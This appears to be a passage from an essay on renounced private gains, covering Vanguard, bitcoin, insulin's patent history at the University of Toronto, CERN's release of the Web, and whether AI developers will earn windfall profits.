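The forgone gains were larger when the creator might have owned a company. John Bogle founded Vanguard, which sold the first index fund for ordinary investors. An index fund holds all the shares in a market index, so it needs no highly paid managers to choose them. Vanguard now runs more than $10 trillion in such funds, according to the podcast hosts Gilbert and Rosenthal (2026) in *Vanguard*. Vanguard's funds own the company, so the people who invest in them do too. Instead of earning profits for separate shareholders, as an ordinary fund company does, Vanguard charges these investors roughly what it costs to run.

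Bogle had owned 28% of his previous firm, Wellington Management. BlackRock, a fund company of comparable size with ordinary shareholders, has a market value of well over $100 billion, so a 28% stake in a similar company would be worth at least $28 billion. Bogle ended up with about $80 million, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *John Bogle Couldn’t Really Succeed Until He Got Fired*.

But Bogle never had the $28 billion to refuse. In January 1974, the partners he had brought in through a merger fired him from Wellington Management, where they held 40% of the shares. He was still chairman of the mutual funds that Wellington managed, which had their own boards, and he persuaded the directors to set up a new company, Vanguard, to handle the funds' administration. At first Vanguard could not do the profitable parts of the business, which were choosing investments and selling the funds.

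In *The Road Less Traveled* (2017), Bogle lists idealism among his reasons for choosing mutual ownership and adds "a less noble motive: I wanted to survive". Mutual ownership may have been his only way to stay in the industry, and he gave the new firm perhaps one chance in ten of lasting. Its funds held $1.4 billion when he founded it, according to Bogle Center's *Designing a New Mutual Fund Industry* (2007). He also said that if he had still been running Wellington, he would probably have been "rich as Croesus."

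However, Bogle had talked publicly about turning Wellington into a mutual company for several years before his dismissal, and his 1951 student thesis argued that funds should put their investors first. He also stayed at Vanguard for decades as it grew, although he could have used his reputation to start a profitable rival. That choice probably cost him a good deal, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. It did not cost him a BlackRock-sized fortune, because Vanguard grew so large by charging less than companies that had to pay shareholders. When Bogle wrote his essay, 43 years after Vanguard's founding, no competitor had copied its mutual structure.

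### Nakamoto's bitcoin

Satoshi Nakamoto may have forgone the largest gain of all. The name is a pseudonym for the unidentified person or group that released the digital currency bitcoin in 2009. The software awards new coins to the computers that keep the network running, and in the first months few of those computers belonged to anyone but Nakamoto. *Could Satoshi's Bitcoin Become the Market's Biggest Supply Shock?* (Daodu, 2026) reports that about 1.1 million coins sit in wallets from that period. When bitcoin reached about $126,000 in October 2025, those coins were worth nearly $140 billion.

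If Nakamoto is alive, has access to the coins and has decided never to spend them, this is by far the largest private gain any inventor has declined. Nobody can tell whether any of that is true. Spending a bitcoin requires a private key, a long secret number that can't be replaced if lost. Nakamoto stopped communicating in 2011 and may have died, or may have thrown away the keys when the coins were worth little. In either case the coins would sit untouched, just as they would if Nakamoto had chosen not to spend them.

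A living Nakamoto would also have selfish reasons to wait. Moving the coins could help investigators, tax authorities and kidnappers find their owner, and selling many of them at once would push down the price, so the full $140 billion was never really available. When Nakamoto left in the spring of 2011, a bitcoin cost about a dollar, so the holding was worth roughly $1 million rather than $140 billion.

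Nakamoto could have given up the coins in a way anyone could verify, by sending them to an address that nobody can spend from, but that never happened. Whoever has the keys can still spend them, and others might be able to take them too. Daodu considers what would happen to the price if a thief with a quantum computer did so. The estimate of 1.1 million coins is an inference from patterns in bitcoin's early records.

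### The largest sacrifice with good evidence

Among these cases, Volvo's is probably the largest renunciation supported by reasonable evidence. Volvo owned the patent on its seat belt, and other companies used the design without paying. Volvo gave up about $280 million in today's money, minus whatever the belt added to its reputation. Even that overstates what the company knowingly gave up, since it could have known little about future demand.

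The Curies more likely understood what they were doing, but the sum was smaller. A 5% royalty on 200 grams of radium at the 1921 price would have earned them $1 million, or about $18 million today. Both the royalty and the quantity are guesses, but they would have to be far higher for the total to reach even a billion dollars.

The amounts that AI founders may have to decide about are far larger than those in any well-documented precedent. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, so a person with a thousandth of the company held about six times the $280 million that Volvo gave up. A company at the windfall threshold would earn $280 million in about two hours.

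### Would there be an AI windfall to give up?

Those comparisons rest on the assumption that AI developers will eventually earn what their investors expect. People disagree sharply about this. Both sides think AI will be enormously useful, but they disagree mostly about how much of its value developers can capture.

The case for huge AI profits starts from wages. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed to go public in May 2026 and claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion, more than a fifth of gross world product. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications, Fortune (2026) reports. The figures exclude China and Russia. The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on information technology and software, so Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, infers that the rest of the claimed market must be the pay of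 office workers whom SpaceX expects AI to replace. He puts that pay at about $30 trillion a year worldwide.

An addressable market is the most revenue a company could win, according to Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). It is neither a forecast nor a measure of profit. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that when SpaceX filed, its only profitable unit was its satellite internet service.

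Still, the reasoning behind the number has some merit. A firm that pays an accountant $80,000 a year should be willing to pay almost as much for software that does the same work. If the software costs $5,000 a year to run, the developer and the firm can divide the remaining $75,000. By Nordhaus's formula, the developer would charge $72,500 if it could keep 90% of that saving and $10,250 if it could keep 7%. A developer with no serious competitor might get close to $72,500. If three competitors sell equally good software, the price will probably end up below $10,250.

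Graylin, who has invested in more than a hundred start-ups and studies the economics of AI at Stanford, expects the low price. He argues that customers have little loyalty to any one model, that Chinese laboratories can make money at a tenth of American training costs even while publishing their models, and that most work does not need the best model. He also cites a study he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson of 51 companies that had used AI successfully. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked mostly alone and passed only difficult cases to people. Graylin says that the companies using AI keep this gain at first and later pass it on to their customers through lower prices. The study supports him less than he suggests, because it measures how much productivity rose, not how much of the resulting value these companies paid to AI developers.

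Prices are better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. Nordhaus assumed that an innovator's share erodes by 20% a year. A 13-fold fall in cost is a 92% drop, so a developer that stopped improving its model could lose most of its income from that model within a year or so.

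But developers keep releasing new models. Their own costs fall along with their prices, and many customers move to the newest model each time and pay a premium for it. A company that stays a few months ahead, year after year, could therefore still earn a lot, even though the low prices of old models show that users eventually get nearly all the value of any particular advance. The money may also go to whoever owns scarce computers. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, Axios reports, and NVIDIA's profits already exceed those of any AI developer.

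Investors have misjudged how much of an innovation's value companies can keep before. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of American computer, software and communications companies rose by about $5.8 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would be justified if the companies could keep about 90% of the value of their innovations. If they kept 7%, the rise should have been $410 billion. Graylin's example is Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet and became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then fell by more than 85%, even though its revenue kept growing and the internet fulfilled its admirers' hopes.

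Nordhaus also expected profits in the new industries to stay low because information is cheap to copy and competitors can enter easily. That prediction has proved less accurate, as Alphabet became the most profitable company of 2025. Its search engine relies on information that rivals cannot easily copy, and on habits and contracts that keep users and advertisers from leaving. An AI developer with similar advantages could do far better than the historical average.

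An AI company could earn a windfall while keeping only a small share of the value it creates. If AI took over half of the $30 trillion of office work, cost little to run, and let developers keep 7% of the wages saved, they would together make $1.05 trillion a year, not far below the windfall threshold for a single company. If their share then eroded for five years and no new advances restored it, they would still make about $390 billion a year, more than twice Aramco's record profit. Graylin is probably right that no laboratory will collect tens of trillions of dollars. But a windfall as O'Keefe and colleagues define it requires a profit equal to only about 4% of the $30 trillion, and one company might still earn that much despite strong competition.

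Founders and early investors can sell their shares before anyone knows whether the company will justify its share price. Cisco shareholders who sold in March 2000 kept the money, and the shares did not return to that month's peak until December 2025.

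## Institutions: insulin and the University of Toronto

The scientists who discovered insulin sold their patent rights to the University of Toronto for $1 each. Their decision left letters, contracts and a stream of royalties that ran until 1956, whereas hardly any paperwork explains why Volvo charged nothing for its seat belt. The insulin case is the best available evidence that a profession's rules, backed by an institution, can lead people to turn down money actually on offer. The university kept the patent, however, licensing it for 5% of sales and using it to stop a drug company from taking over the American market.

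### A rule against profiting from remedies

Insulin is a hormone from the pancreas that controls blood sugar. People whose bodies stop making it have type 1 diabetes, and before 1922 they usually died within months. In May 1921 Frederick Banting, a young surgeon, and Charles Best, a student, began trying to extract the hormone from dogs in the physiologist John Macleod's Toronto laboratory. The biochemist James Collip joined them and purified the extract. In January 1922 an injection of it revived Leonard Thompson, a diabetic close to death.

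Banting and Macleod were doctors, and their profession considered it unethical "for any physician to derive financial benefit from the sale" of a substance that relieved suffering, in Macleod's words (quoted in Cassier and Sinding, 2008, *Patenting in the public interest*). Doctors also objected to anything that restricted the supply of such a substance. Many pharmacists agreed. Quebec's pharmacy association called patents "a curse to the physician, the pharmacist and the public" (Fuller, 2025, *The impact of biotechnology on the global insulin market*).

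German doctors and companies had fewer qualms about patenting medicines. Georg Zülzer, a Berlin physician, treated eight diabetics with a pancreatic extract between 1906 and 1908. The chemical company that funded his experiments obtained German, British and American patents on the extract (de Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez, 2022, *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*). The extract caused fever and vomiting in patients, and the company withdrew its funding. But the patents show that patent offices would accept a diabetes remedy made from pancreas, and that a company would invest in one.

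On April 12, 1922, the Toronto group proposed a plan to the university's president, Robert Falconer, that kept the doctors' names off the patent. Best and Collip, the "two lay members" of the team, would apply for it and hand it to the university. *The Manufacture of Insulin*, an online exhibition by the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library, quotes their letter. The patent's only purpose would be to prevent other people from taking one out. Once the group had published the method, anyone could make the extract, "but no one could secure a profitable monopoly."

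American law interfered with this plan, because a patent could be invalid if it left out a main inventor, and Banting had started the project. In August 1922 a patent lawyer for Eli Lilly, the Indianapolis drug company helping to produce insulin, suggested a solution. He wrote that Americans had no prejudice against a doctor who applied for a patent, provided that the doctor transferred it to an institution and took no personal benefit.

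Banting gave in, and in January 1923 he, Best and Collip signed the *Assignment to the Governors of the University of Toronto* (1923). The token dollar was meant to make the transfer a binding sale. Banting was still unhappy, and on January 27 he wrote again to object to patents, in his *Letter to Sir Robert Falconer regarding Banting's views on patents* (1923). Fuller writes that the inventors also insisted that the university explain publicly why it had a patent, to protect their reputations.

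These events are hard to explain without the medical rule. Banting did not want his name on a patent at all, while his two colleagues without medical degrees were willing to sign from the start. If personal generosity had been the whole explanation, the group would probably not have divided along professional lines. Banting may also have feared other doctors' disapproval, but that would be one way the rule influenced him.

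### Kendall's terms for thyroxine

Two days before the group wrote to Falconer, Macleod's colleague Edward Kendall told him about a more profitable arrangement. Kendall, an American chemist, had isolated and patented the thyroid hormone thyroxine. He shared the rights with the Mayo brothers, founders of the Mayo Clinic, and the University of Minnesota. He and the Mayos then transferred their shares to the university, on condition that it manage the drug in the interests of the medical profession.

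Minnesota gave one company, Squibb, an exclusive licence. The university set the price of thyroxine, approved every advertisement and went through Squibb's books twice a year. It took half of Squibb's profits on the drug, which came to between 5% and 10% of the price. Its governors could pay Kendall up to 10% of what the university received.

Kendall told Macleod that he had not asked for this share, but he plainly thought inventors should have one. He saw no more reason to deny a share to the person who isolated the active part of the pancreas than to the inventor of "a new wireless telephone". If enough scientists took a share, he expected "all the old time prejudice" to vanish.

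Toronto copied Minnesota's controls over price, quality and advertising. It rejected the permanent exclusive licence and the payment to inventors.

Kendall's letter makes insulin a much better case of renunciation than the polio vaccine. Salk's lawyers expected any patent to be of doubtful value. Kendall, a respected scientist, had told Macleod how to patent a hormone, how to license it and what share the inventor might receive, and the group still asked for nothing. But the letter also shows that the professional rule did not make renunciation inevitable. Kendall worked closely with doctors and heard the same objections, yet he found a way to be paid that his university accepted. The rule made renunciation likely in Toronto, where two of the leading scientists were doctors who took it seriously.

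### The Insulin Committee

Falconer set up the Insulin Committee to manage the patents. It consisted of three of the university's governors, including Falconer, and took advice from the four discoverers and the director of the Connaught laboratories, the university's non-profit producer of vaccines and antitoxins. The patent lawyer Charles Riches later joined them.

The committee's first problem was that almost nobody could get insulin. Collip found that his method failed in large batches, and in the spring of 1922 Toronto ran out. Macleod then accepted an offer of help from George Clowes, Lilly's research director, whom he had told the previous December that it was too soon. On May 30, 1922, the university gave Lilly an exclusive licence for the United States, Mexico and South America, for an experimental period of about a year.

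The University of Toronto and Lilly both took a risk. Badertscher and Rutty (2020) report in *Insulin at 100* that Lilly set aside $250,000, or 6% of its capital, for large-scale production. In return for a long head start, Lilly had to supply insulin free during the clinical trials and then sell it at cost until the exclusive period ended.

Clowes soon asked the committee to extend Lilly's licence to January 1924 so that the company could recover its investment and "saturate" the American market. J. K. Lilly, the company's president, went further and argued that his firm should remain the only American producer. He conceded that this might look "to a degree selfish" but said that competitors would have to spend heavily on advertising, which would make insulin more expensive. The committee refused. It had always said it would license other firms once the process worked, and it expected competition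 to lower prices.

From the middle of 1923 the committee granted non-exclusive licences on strict terms. An applicant had to describe its factory, its experience with biological products, its scientists' training and its source of pancreases. The committee turned down several firms it thought were poorly equipped. It twice rejected the Digestive Ferments Company of Detroit, which made another pancreatic extract for diabetics, because it did not want patients to confuse that extract with insulin.

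Licensed companies sent samples of their insulin to the committee's own laboratory for testing, and could not advertise until the committee had approved the wording. They also had to accept limits on price. If the university and a company disagreed about the price, three auditors decided it. The university paid one, the company paid another, and they shared the cost of the third. The company had to adopt the auditors' price or give up its licence. Because the Connaught laboratories made insulin themselves, the committee knew what it cost to produce and could tell when a company was overcharging.

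The University of Toronto kept the patent instead of putting insulin into the public domain because a badly made batch could kill. Without the patent, the university would have had no authority over anyone who sold one. No government regulator in Canada, Britain or the United States at the time had powers over a drug comparable to those the patent gave the university.

The 5% royalty was the most controversial part of the system. TIME reported in 1923 that an adequate dose cost between 30 and 75 cents a day, so the royalty came to between $5 and $14 a year, when American factory workers earned around $24 a week. Macleod admitted that a severe diabetic paid a "considerable" yearly tax to the university.

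Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), the public body to which Toronto had given its British patent, thought the university should charge no royalties. In 1924 it offered Toronto the North American rights to an improved process developed by its chemist Harold Dudley, on condition that Toronto took no royalty on it. The MRC argued that the sick ended up paying any royalty, and that controlling quality was the only good reason to patent a medicine. Toronto replied that it tested American companies' insulin free of charge, while British companies paid for their tests. This was a reasonable defence of some royalty, but not necessarily of 5%, since the royalties also funded medical research.

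### The Walden patent

In the autumn of 1922, Lilly's chemist George Walden was investigating why some batches of insulin lost their strength. A protein's electric charge depends on the acidity of the liquid around it. At one acidity, the isoelectric point, its positive and negative charges cancel out, and the molecules tend to clump together and sink. Walden noticed that insulin was settling out of the weak batches this way, and that the sediment was far purer than anything he had made before. By adjusting the acidity, he could collect the insulin and leave most of the impurities behind. He described the result as ten to a hundred times as pure as the best earlier product.

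Lilly applied for an American patent. Cassier and Sinding date the application to September 1922, when the committee's minutes recorded a protest about it. Badertscher and Rutty say Walden filed in March 1923. The September application may have covered an earlier version of his method.

The 1922 contract left Lilly free to patent Walden's work in the United States and keep the patent. Lilly had to tell Toronto about every improvement it made. It also had to patent improvements in Canada, and in any other country Toronto chose, and hand those patents over. But this patenting requirement did not apply in the United States, by far the largest market.

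Lilly's application claimed the purified insulin as well as Walden's process. A rival can avoid a process patent by finding another way to make the product, but a product patent covers the substance however it is made. In April 1923 Riches warned the committee that if the patent office accepted the product claims, Lilly would have an absolute monopoly on American insulin.

Toronto's own claim to a patent was uncertain. Nobody yet knew insulin's chemical structure, so the university's application defined it by its effects, as a pancreatic extract pure enough to give patients repeatedly and able to relieve the symptoms of diabetes. Dudley and Henry Dale, whom the MRC had sent to Toronto, thought this definition so vague that the patent might not survive a challenge. John Murlin, a physiologist at the University of Rochester who had his own extract, objected that insulin occurred naturally and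 that researchers could claim only their methods. These were serious arguments, and a similar one helped defeat an American vitamin D patent in 1943. But no patent office or court accepted them against Toronto, which received its American patent in October 1923.

The university first asked Lilly to narrow its claims, without success. It then supported a rival application from Philip Shaffer, a biochemist in St. Louis who had been working on a similar principle. If Shaffer could show that he had the idea first, Lilly might lose its patent altogether.

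On April 8, 1923, Clowes telegraphed Macleod to offer a settlement. He still maintained that Lilly was entitled to "the strongest possible patents on our discoveries", but said the company would do nothing to embarrass the university. Lilly would give up the Walden patent if every other licensee had to do the same with its own inventions. Two days later the committee agreed to create a patent pool. Each company would assign any patent on insulin to the university, which could let the others use it. Toronto rewrote Walden's application to cover only the process, and later decided that Lilly should receive no royalties from competitors who used it.

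Cassier and Sinding think that Lilly gave way because it valued its work with Toronto's scientists and did not want a public fight with the discoverers of insulin. This is plausible, but Lilly had commercial reasons too. Its exclusive licence was about to expire, and it needed a new one from the university to stay in business. The pool also protected Lilly from being overtaken, because if a competitor invented something better than Walden's process, Lilly could use it. Clowes wrote in his telegram that the pool would protect "the industrial leadership to which we are certainly entitled".

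Lilly benefited from the deal. In June 1923 it received a permanent, though no longer exclusive, licence and the right to use its brand name, Iletin, in the United States. J. K. Lilly later said that insulin had "revolutionized our place in the industry". Fuller, who has campaigned for patients' access to older insulins, blames the exclusive licence for what she calls a 60-year virtual monopoly. Badertscher, who teaches at a school named after the Lilly family, emphasises the company's investment and engineering. The licence and the company's own work probably both mattered. In 1923 Lilly bought pancreases from more than a million animals, and few competitors could have matched that even if they had started on the same day.

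If the scientists had published their method without patenting it, as the Curies did with radium, Toronto would have had nothing to bargain with. Publication would have stopped anyone from patenting the original extract, but Lilly could still have patented the purer insulin that patients wanted. Denmark is a partial comparison, because insulin could not be patented there. According to Dale, the local insulin committee could not control production, and a company more interested in profit than quality obstructed its work.

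Toronto could impose its terms because companies needed a licence from it. This gave it more direct control than a charity has when its only power is to choose a company's directors, as with OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Three parties and the four tests

The inventors, the university and Lilly all gave up something, but only the inventors clearly renounced a private gain.

The inventors could have profited from the patent, because companies did pay for it. According to Badertscher and Rutty, royalties reached C$8 million by the time they ended in 1956, well over C$100 million in today's money. At a 5% royalty, that implies sales of roughly C$160 million. Under Kendall's terms, the inventors would have received up to C$800,000, or about C$267,000 each. If they had kept the patent and charged the same royalty, they would have received all C$8 million. Because patients died without insulin, the inventors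 could probably have charged much more.

These figures are a little too high, because some of the royalties came from other people's later patents. They also leave out the British market, where the MRC charged nothing. But they are based on money that companies actually paid, so they are more reliable than the estimates for Volvo or Salk.

The inventors also met the ownership test. In January 1922 they had promised the Connaught laboratories not to patent anything with a commercial firm for an initial period, but they still held the rights, and the university needed their signatures. They met the knowledge test because they could see how many people wanted the drug, and Kendall had told Macleod what an inventor might earn.

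The inventors' net financial loss is harder to judge. Banting and Macleod won the Nobel Prize in 1923, and Canada's parliament voted Banting a lifetime annuity of C$7,500. He collected about C$130,000 before he died in 1941, roughly half of what a third of Kendall's share would have brought by 1956. The university created a research department for Banting and Best, and a private donor endowed a C$600,000 research fund in Banting's name. Part of the royalty income supported research at the institutions where the inventors worked. Badertscher and Rutty refer to Collip's "royalties", some of which he spent on his laboratory, so the inventors may have had more say over the money than the $1 story suggests.

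Most of these rewards, like Salk's fame, came from the discovery itself, though Parliament might have been less generous to someone already rich from the drug. Even after subtracting the annuity, the inventors gave up a good deal of money.

| | Availability | Ownership | Knowledge | Net cost | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banting, Best and Collip | Yes, companies paid C$8 million | Yes, until January 1923 | Yes, from Kendall's letter and obvious demand | Substantial, partly offset by public rewards | Real renunciation |
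| University of Toronto | Yes | Yes, from January 1923 | Yes | Kept a 5% royalty but gave up monopoly profits | Partial renunciation |
| Lilly, Walden patent | Yes, in the United States | Yes, under the 1922 contract | Yes | Close to zero, since it gained a permanent licence and its rivals' patents | An exchange |

The university renounced part of what it could have earned from insulin. It could have auctioned a permanent exclusive licence, and Lilly would certainly have bid. Instead, it limited the price of insulin, which reduced its own royalties because they were a percentage of sales.

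### What happened to the price

By the 1930s Lilly was selling insulin at 3.5% of its initial price, according to *The insulin market reaches 100* (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022).

Toronto was only partly responsible for this. Walden's process made insulin much cheaper to produce, and costs would have fallen no matter who owned the patent. But a monopolist could have kept most of the saving, and the committee had the contracts and cost figures to prevent that. Its supervision was imperfect. In 1941 a federal grand jury indicted Lilly and two other American licensees for fixing insulin prices, and they paid fines without contesting the charge.

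The university lost its hold on the industry when its patents expired. The main American patent ran out in 1940 and Walden's in 1946. In 1941 Congress ordered the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test every batch. Lilly announced in December 1942 that it would send its samples only to the FDA, and it no longer felt obliged to get the committee's approval. The FDA had taken over quality control, but nobody took over the control of prices.

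Insulin stayed cheap for decades. In 1962 a Lilly vice-president boasted that the company had cut the price of insulin thirteen times since 1923 and raised it once, so the end of Toronto's control cannot by itself explain why insulin later became expensive.

New products and new patents explain more of it. In August 1978 Genentech, a Californian start-up, announced that it had cloned the gene for human insulin. The next day, Fuller writes, it applied for a patent and signed an exclusive licence with Lilly. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in the early 1980s at two or three times the price of animal insulin. Companies then moved on to analogues, versions of the molecule altered to act faster or last longer. Beran and colleagues point to a commercial reason for the move: a company can patent an analogue but not the natural human molecule.

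A vial of Humalog, Lilly's first analogue, cost $21 in the United States in 1999 and $322 in 2019. At the 2019 price, someone who used 40 units a day would have paid about $4,700 a year. Beran and colleagues estimate that a manufacturer could supply most analogues for $133 a year and still make a 30% profit. They also say middlemen between the factory and the pharmacy took much of the money.

American prices have since fallen sharply. Lilly cut Humalog's list price by 70% in late 2023, and has sold an unbranded version for $25 a vial since May of that year. The other two large producers, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, made similar cuts. All three acted shortly before a rule change in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, would have made high list prices very costly to them. Medicare, which covers older Americans, caps what its patients pay for insulin at $35 a month. In January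 2026 California began offering a long-acting analogue at $55 for five pens, or about $37 a vial. Fuller's average American price of $99 a vial predates these cuts. She puts median prices in poorer countries at $9 to $29, but notes that many people there cannot get insulin at all.

Researchers disagree about whether analogues were worth the extra money. Jeremy Greene and Kevin Riggs, quoted in InSight+ (2015), argue that each generation of insulin was safer, more effective or more convenient than the last. Beran and colleagues accept that some patients benefit, but say nobody has shown that analogues control blood sugar better for patients in general. In 2019 Americans could still buy human insulin at Walmart for $25 a vial, so the high prices applied to the analogues.

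The insulin that Banting and his colleagues gave away later became hard to find. Once the patents expired, anyone could legally make insulin from animal pancreases, but manufacturers weren't required to. Lilly and Novo Nordisk had built expensive factories for human insulin and did not want to maintain a competing product. Fuller reports that by 2006 manufacturers had withdrawn 33 animal insulins from sale, none for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Some patients who felt worse on human insulin campaigned to keep animal insulin available, and succeeded in Britain and Canada.

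Toronto had tried to bind companies that later improved insulin. Its June 1923 agreement with Lilly had no end date and required the company to put all its future insulin patents into the pool. The agreement was still effective in the 1930s, when Lilly had to negotiate with the university before it could sell a slower-acting insulin. But Lilly complied because it needed Toronto's patents. By 1978 those patents had been expired for decades, and Genentech had never signed an agreement with Toronto.

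## Competition for users: why the World Wide Web was free

The University of Toronto could collect a 5% royalty on insulin because diabetics had no substitute for it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was in a much weaker position to charge for the World Wide Web software it owned, because at the start of 1993 the Web had few users and a rival system called Gopher was far more popular. CERN was preparing to charge for some of its software when Gopher's owner announced fees, which infuriated Gopher's users. By the end of April, CERN had given away the Web's core software.

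### Gopher's fee

In 1991 a small team at the University of Minnesota wrote Gopher to put campus information online. Organisations with documents to share ran a program called a server, and readers fetched the documents with another, called a client or browser. A Gopher reader chose from a series of menus and could open a document from another continent without knowing where it came from. Tim Berners-Lee, a British software engineer at CERN, put links inside the documents instead of using menus, so clicking a phrase in one document opened another.

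Gopher was simpler than the Web and ran on ordinary personal computers. The best Web browser at the time needed a NeXT workstation, which few people had. Both teams presented their work to internet engineers in San Diego in March 1992. According to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), Berners-Lee suggested combining the two systems, but Gopher's team leader, Mark McCahill, looked at the Web and declined. The Web had a little over 70 servers in May 1993. By April 1994 there were 6,958 known Gopher servers, according to Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone*.

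The University of Minnesota paid for the work behind this success. The team never had more than six core members, who also took turns answering the university's computer helpline. One of them, Bob Alberti, told MinnPost that they "were going broke". In February 1993 the university announced that it would charge some commercial users, according to The History of the Web's *The web's most important decision*. MinnPost puts the fee at hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on the business. Universities and other non-commercial users would still pay nothing.

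Users had contributed code to Gopher for free, and many felt betrayed. John Franks, a mathematician at Northwestern University, had hoped that scholarly journals would publish through Gopher. On March 11, Franks (1993) complained in *FYI* that journals could not afford $5,000 a year and 7.5% of their gross receipts. He thought there was a good chance that "greed has killed gopher", and he called the fee a golden opportunity for the Web. Four days later, someone forwarded his message to the Web's developers.

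The fee was narrower than many people believed. It applied only to commercial sites that used Minnesota's own server software, and companies could run other programmers' Gopher servers for free. McCahill (1993), in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*, had to explain this to a computer magazine that had reported otherwise. If a trade journalist could still misunderstand the terms in September, a company choosing between the two systems in March might well have avoided the risk.

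### How a fee can empty a network

A product has network effects if each user gets more out of it when more people use it. A telephone is useless to its owner if nobody else has one. Information systems also have network effects, because documents attract readers, who in turn attract publishers. The owner of such a system can therefore end up worse off by charging for it, even if the fee seems small compared with what users get.

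Suppose a laboratory invents an information network and 1,000 organisations join. Each member gets 10 cents' worth of information a year from every other member, so membership is worth about $100 a year. Members could switch to a free rival system, whose value to them is spread evenly between nothing and $80 a year. While the laboratory's network is free, everyone prefers it. The laboratory collects no fees, but its scientists read what the members publish, which is worth $50 a year per member, or $50,000 in total.

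Now the laboratory introduces a $30 annual fee. Membership is worth $70 after the fee, so the 125 organisations that could get more than that from the rival leave. The network is then worth $87.50 to each of the 875 remaining members, or $57.50 after the fee, so another 156 leave in the second year.

| | Members | Value to each member, before any fee | Laboratory's total benefit, including fees |
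| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fee | 1,000 | $100.00 | $50,000 |
| Fee, year 1 | 875 | $87.50 | $70,000 |
| Fee, year 2 | 719 | $71.90 | $57,500 |
| Fee, year 3 | 523 | $52.30 | $41,800 |
| Fee, year 4 | 279 | $27.90 | $22,300 |
| Fee, year 5 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The fee seems to work for two years, but in the third the laboratory is worse off than when it charged nothing, and by the fifth it has no network. The real decline would probably be faster, because the example assumes that the rival doesn't improve as members move to it.

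A fee of $15 would have driven nobody away, though, since membership would still have been worth $85. Some fees are therefore safe, but network effects make it hard to know in advance which ones, especially when a free alternative is improving.

### Did the fee kill Gopher?

Several people who were there blame the fee. Berners-Lee called it "an act of treason" in his 1999 book *Weaving the Web*, and wrote that industry "dropped gopher like a hot potato", in a passage that FOLDOC's *gopher* (2001) quotes. He thought the announcement would have done the damage even if the university had never collected a dime. A former IBM employee recalls in Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013) that his project considered publishing through Gopher, worried that running a server might require a licence, and stayed with a web page. The History of the Web adds that IBM refused to support any protocol with restrictive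 licensing internally. (A protocol is the set of rules by which one computer asks another for a file.)

The traffic figures are less clear. Robert Cailliau, Berners-Lee's first collaborator on the Web, remembers that Gopher stagnated once Minnesota asked for royalties. But Gopher's traffic grew by 997% in 1993, the year of the fee, and the Web did not overtake it until the spring of 1994. The Web grew by 341,634% in 1993, but it had started the year with only 0.002% of traffic on the internet's American backbone. Lee also warns that these counts overstate the Web's use relative to Gopher's, because opening a web page usually involves fetching more separate files than opening a Gopher menu.

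Gopher had problems besides the fee. In 1993 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures alongside text. Mosaic could also open Gopher menus, so people could switch to it without losing access to Gopher. Faster modems then made the wait for pictures tolerable. Lee argues that no single cause explains Gopher's decline, and that seems right. The fee probably mattered most to companies and programmers who were deciding which system to build on, and their choices would have affected traffic only later.

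Users did not object to every charge. Lee points out that Mosaic was also a commercial product, and it caused no comparable revolt. A company that disliked NCSA's terms could use another browser, or write its own, and still reach the same Web. Minnesota released its Gopher software under a free licence in 2000, when hardly anyone wanted it.

### CERN's price list

CERN had also been planning to charge fees. Berners-Lee and Cailliau (1993) asked its managers to authorise a set of terms in *World-Wide Web distribution conditions*, a draft dated January 22, 1993, shortly before Minnesota's announcement. They understood that CERN had already agreed to the terms in principle.

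Under these terms, particle physicists everywhere, academic institutes in CERN's member states, and anyone who published free information on the public internet would have paid nothing. Other readers would have paid 50 ECU, or about $60, for each copy of CERN's NeXT or Macintosh browser. (The ECU was a forerunner of the euro.) A company using the Web internally would have paid 500 ECU for a single licence, or 25,000 ECU for up to 500 users. The source code for either browser would have cost 50,000 ECU per site. Firms that wanted to build the software into their own products could have paid a share of CERN's development costs, shared their code, or lent CERN a programmer for six months.

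The draft also listed three pieces of software that CERN would distribute for free under GNU licences: a basic text-only browser, a basic server, and a library of common code that programmers could use to build their own browsers and servers. GNU licences let anyone use and change a program, but people who distribute a modified version generally have to share its source code.

After Minnesota's announcement, Berners-Lee asked CERN to drop all restrictions. iRights.info's *The World Wide Web* reports that CERN feared large computer companies would ignore the Web if they saw any licensing risk. Cailliau had to get CERN's legal service to approve the release. The service had never handled anything like it, and he remembers this taking about six months. If he is right, the legal work began before the Gopher controversy, and Minnesota's fee would have changed the terms of a release that CERN was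 already discussing.

On April 30, 1993, two CERN directors signed a short statement that put the text-only browser, the basic server and the library into the public domain. According to CERN's *Licensing the Web*, CERN gave up "all intellectual property rights to this code", so anyone could use, copy, change or sell it. CERN lost little revenue by doing this, because the January draft had already offered the same three pieces for free. Its main concession was to let companies build closed products on the code without sharing their improvements.

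The statement did not mention the NeXT and Macintosh browsers, which had been on the price list. CERN also said in it that the release set no precedent for its other software. In November 1994 CERN kept the copyright on the next version of its server but still let everyone use and modify it for free. By then CERN worried that a company might turn free software into a proprietary product, which the 1993 release had allowed.

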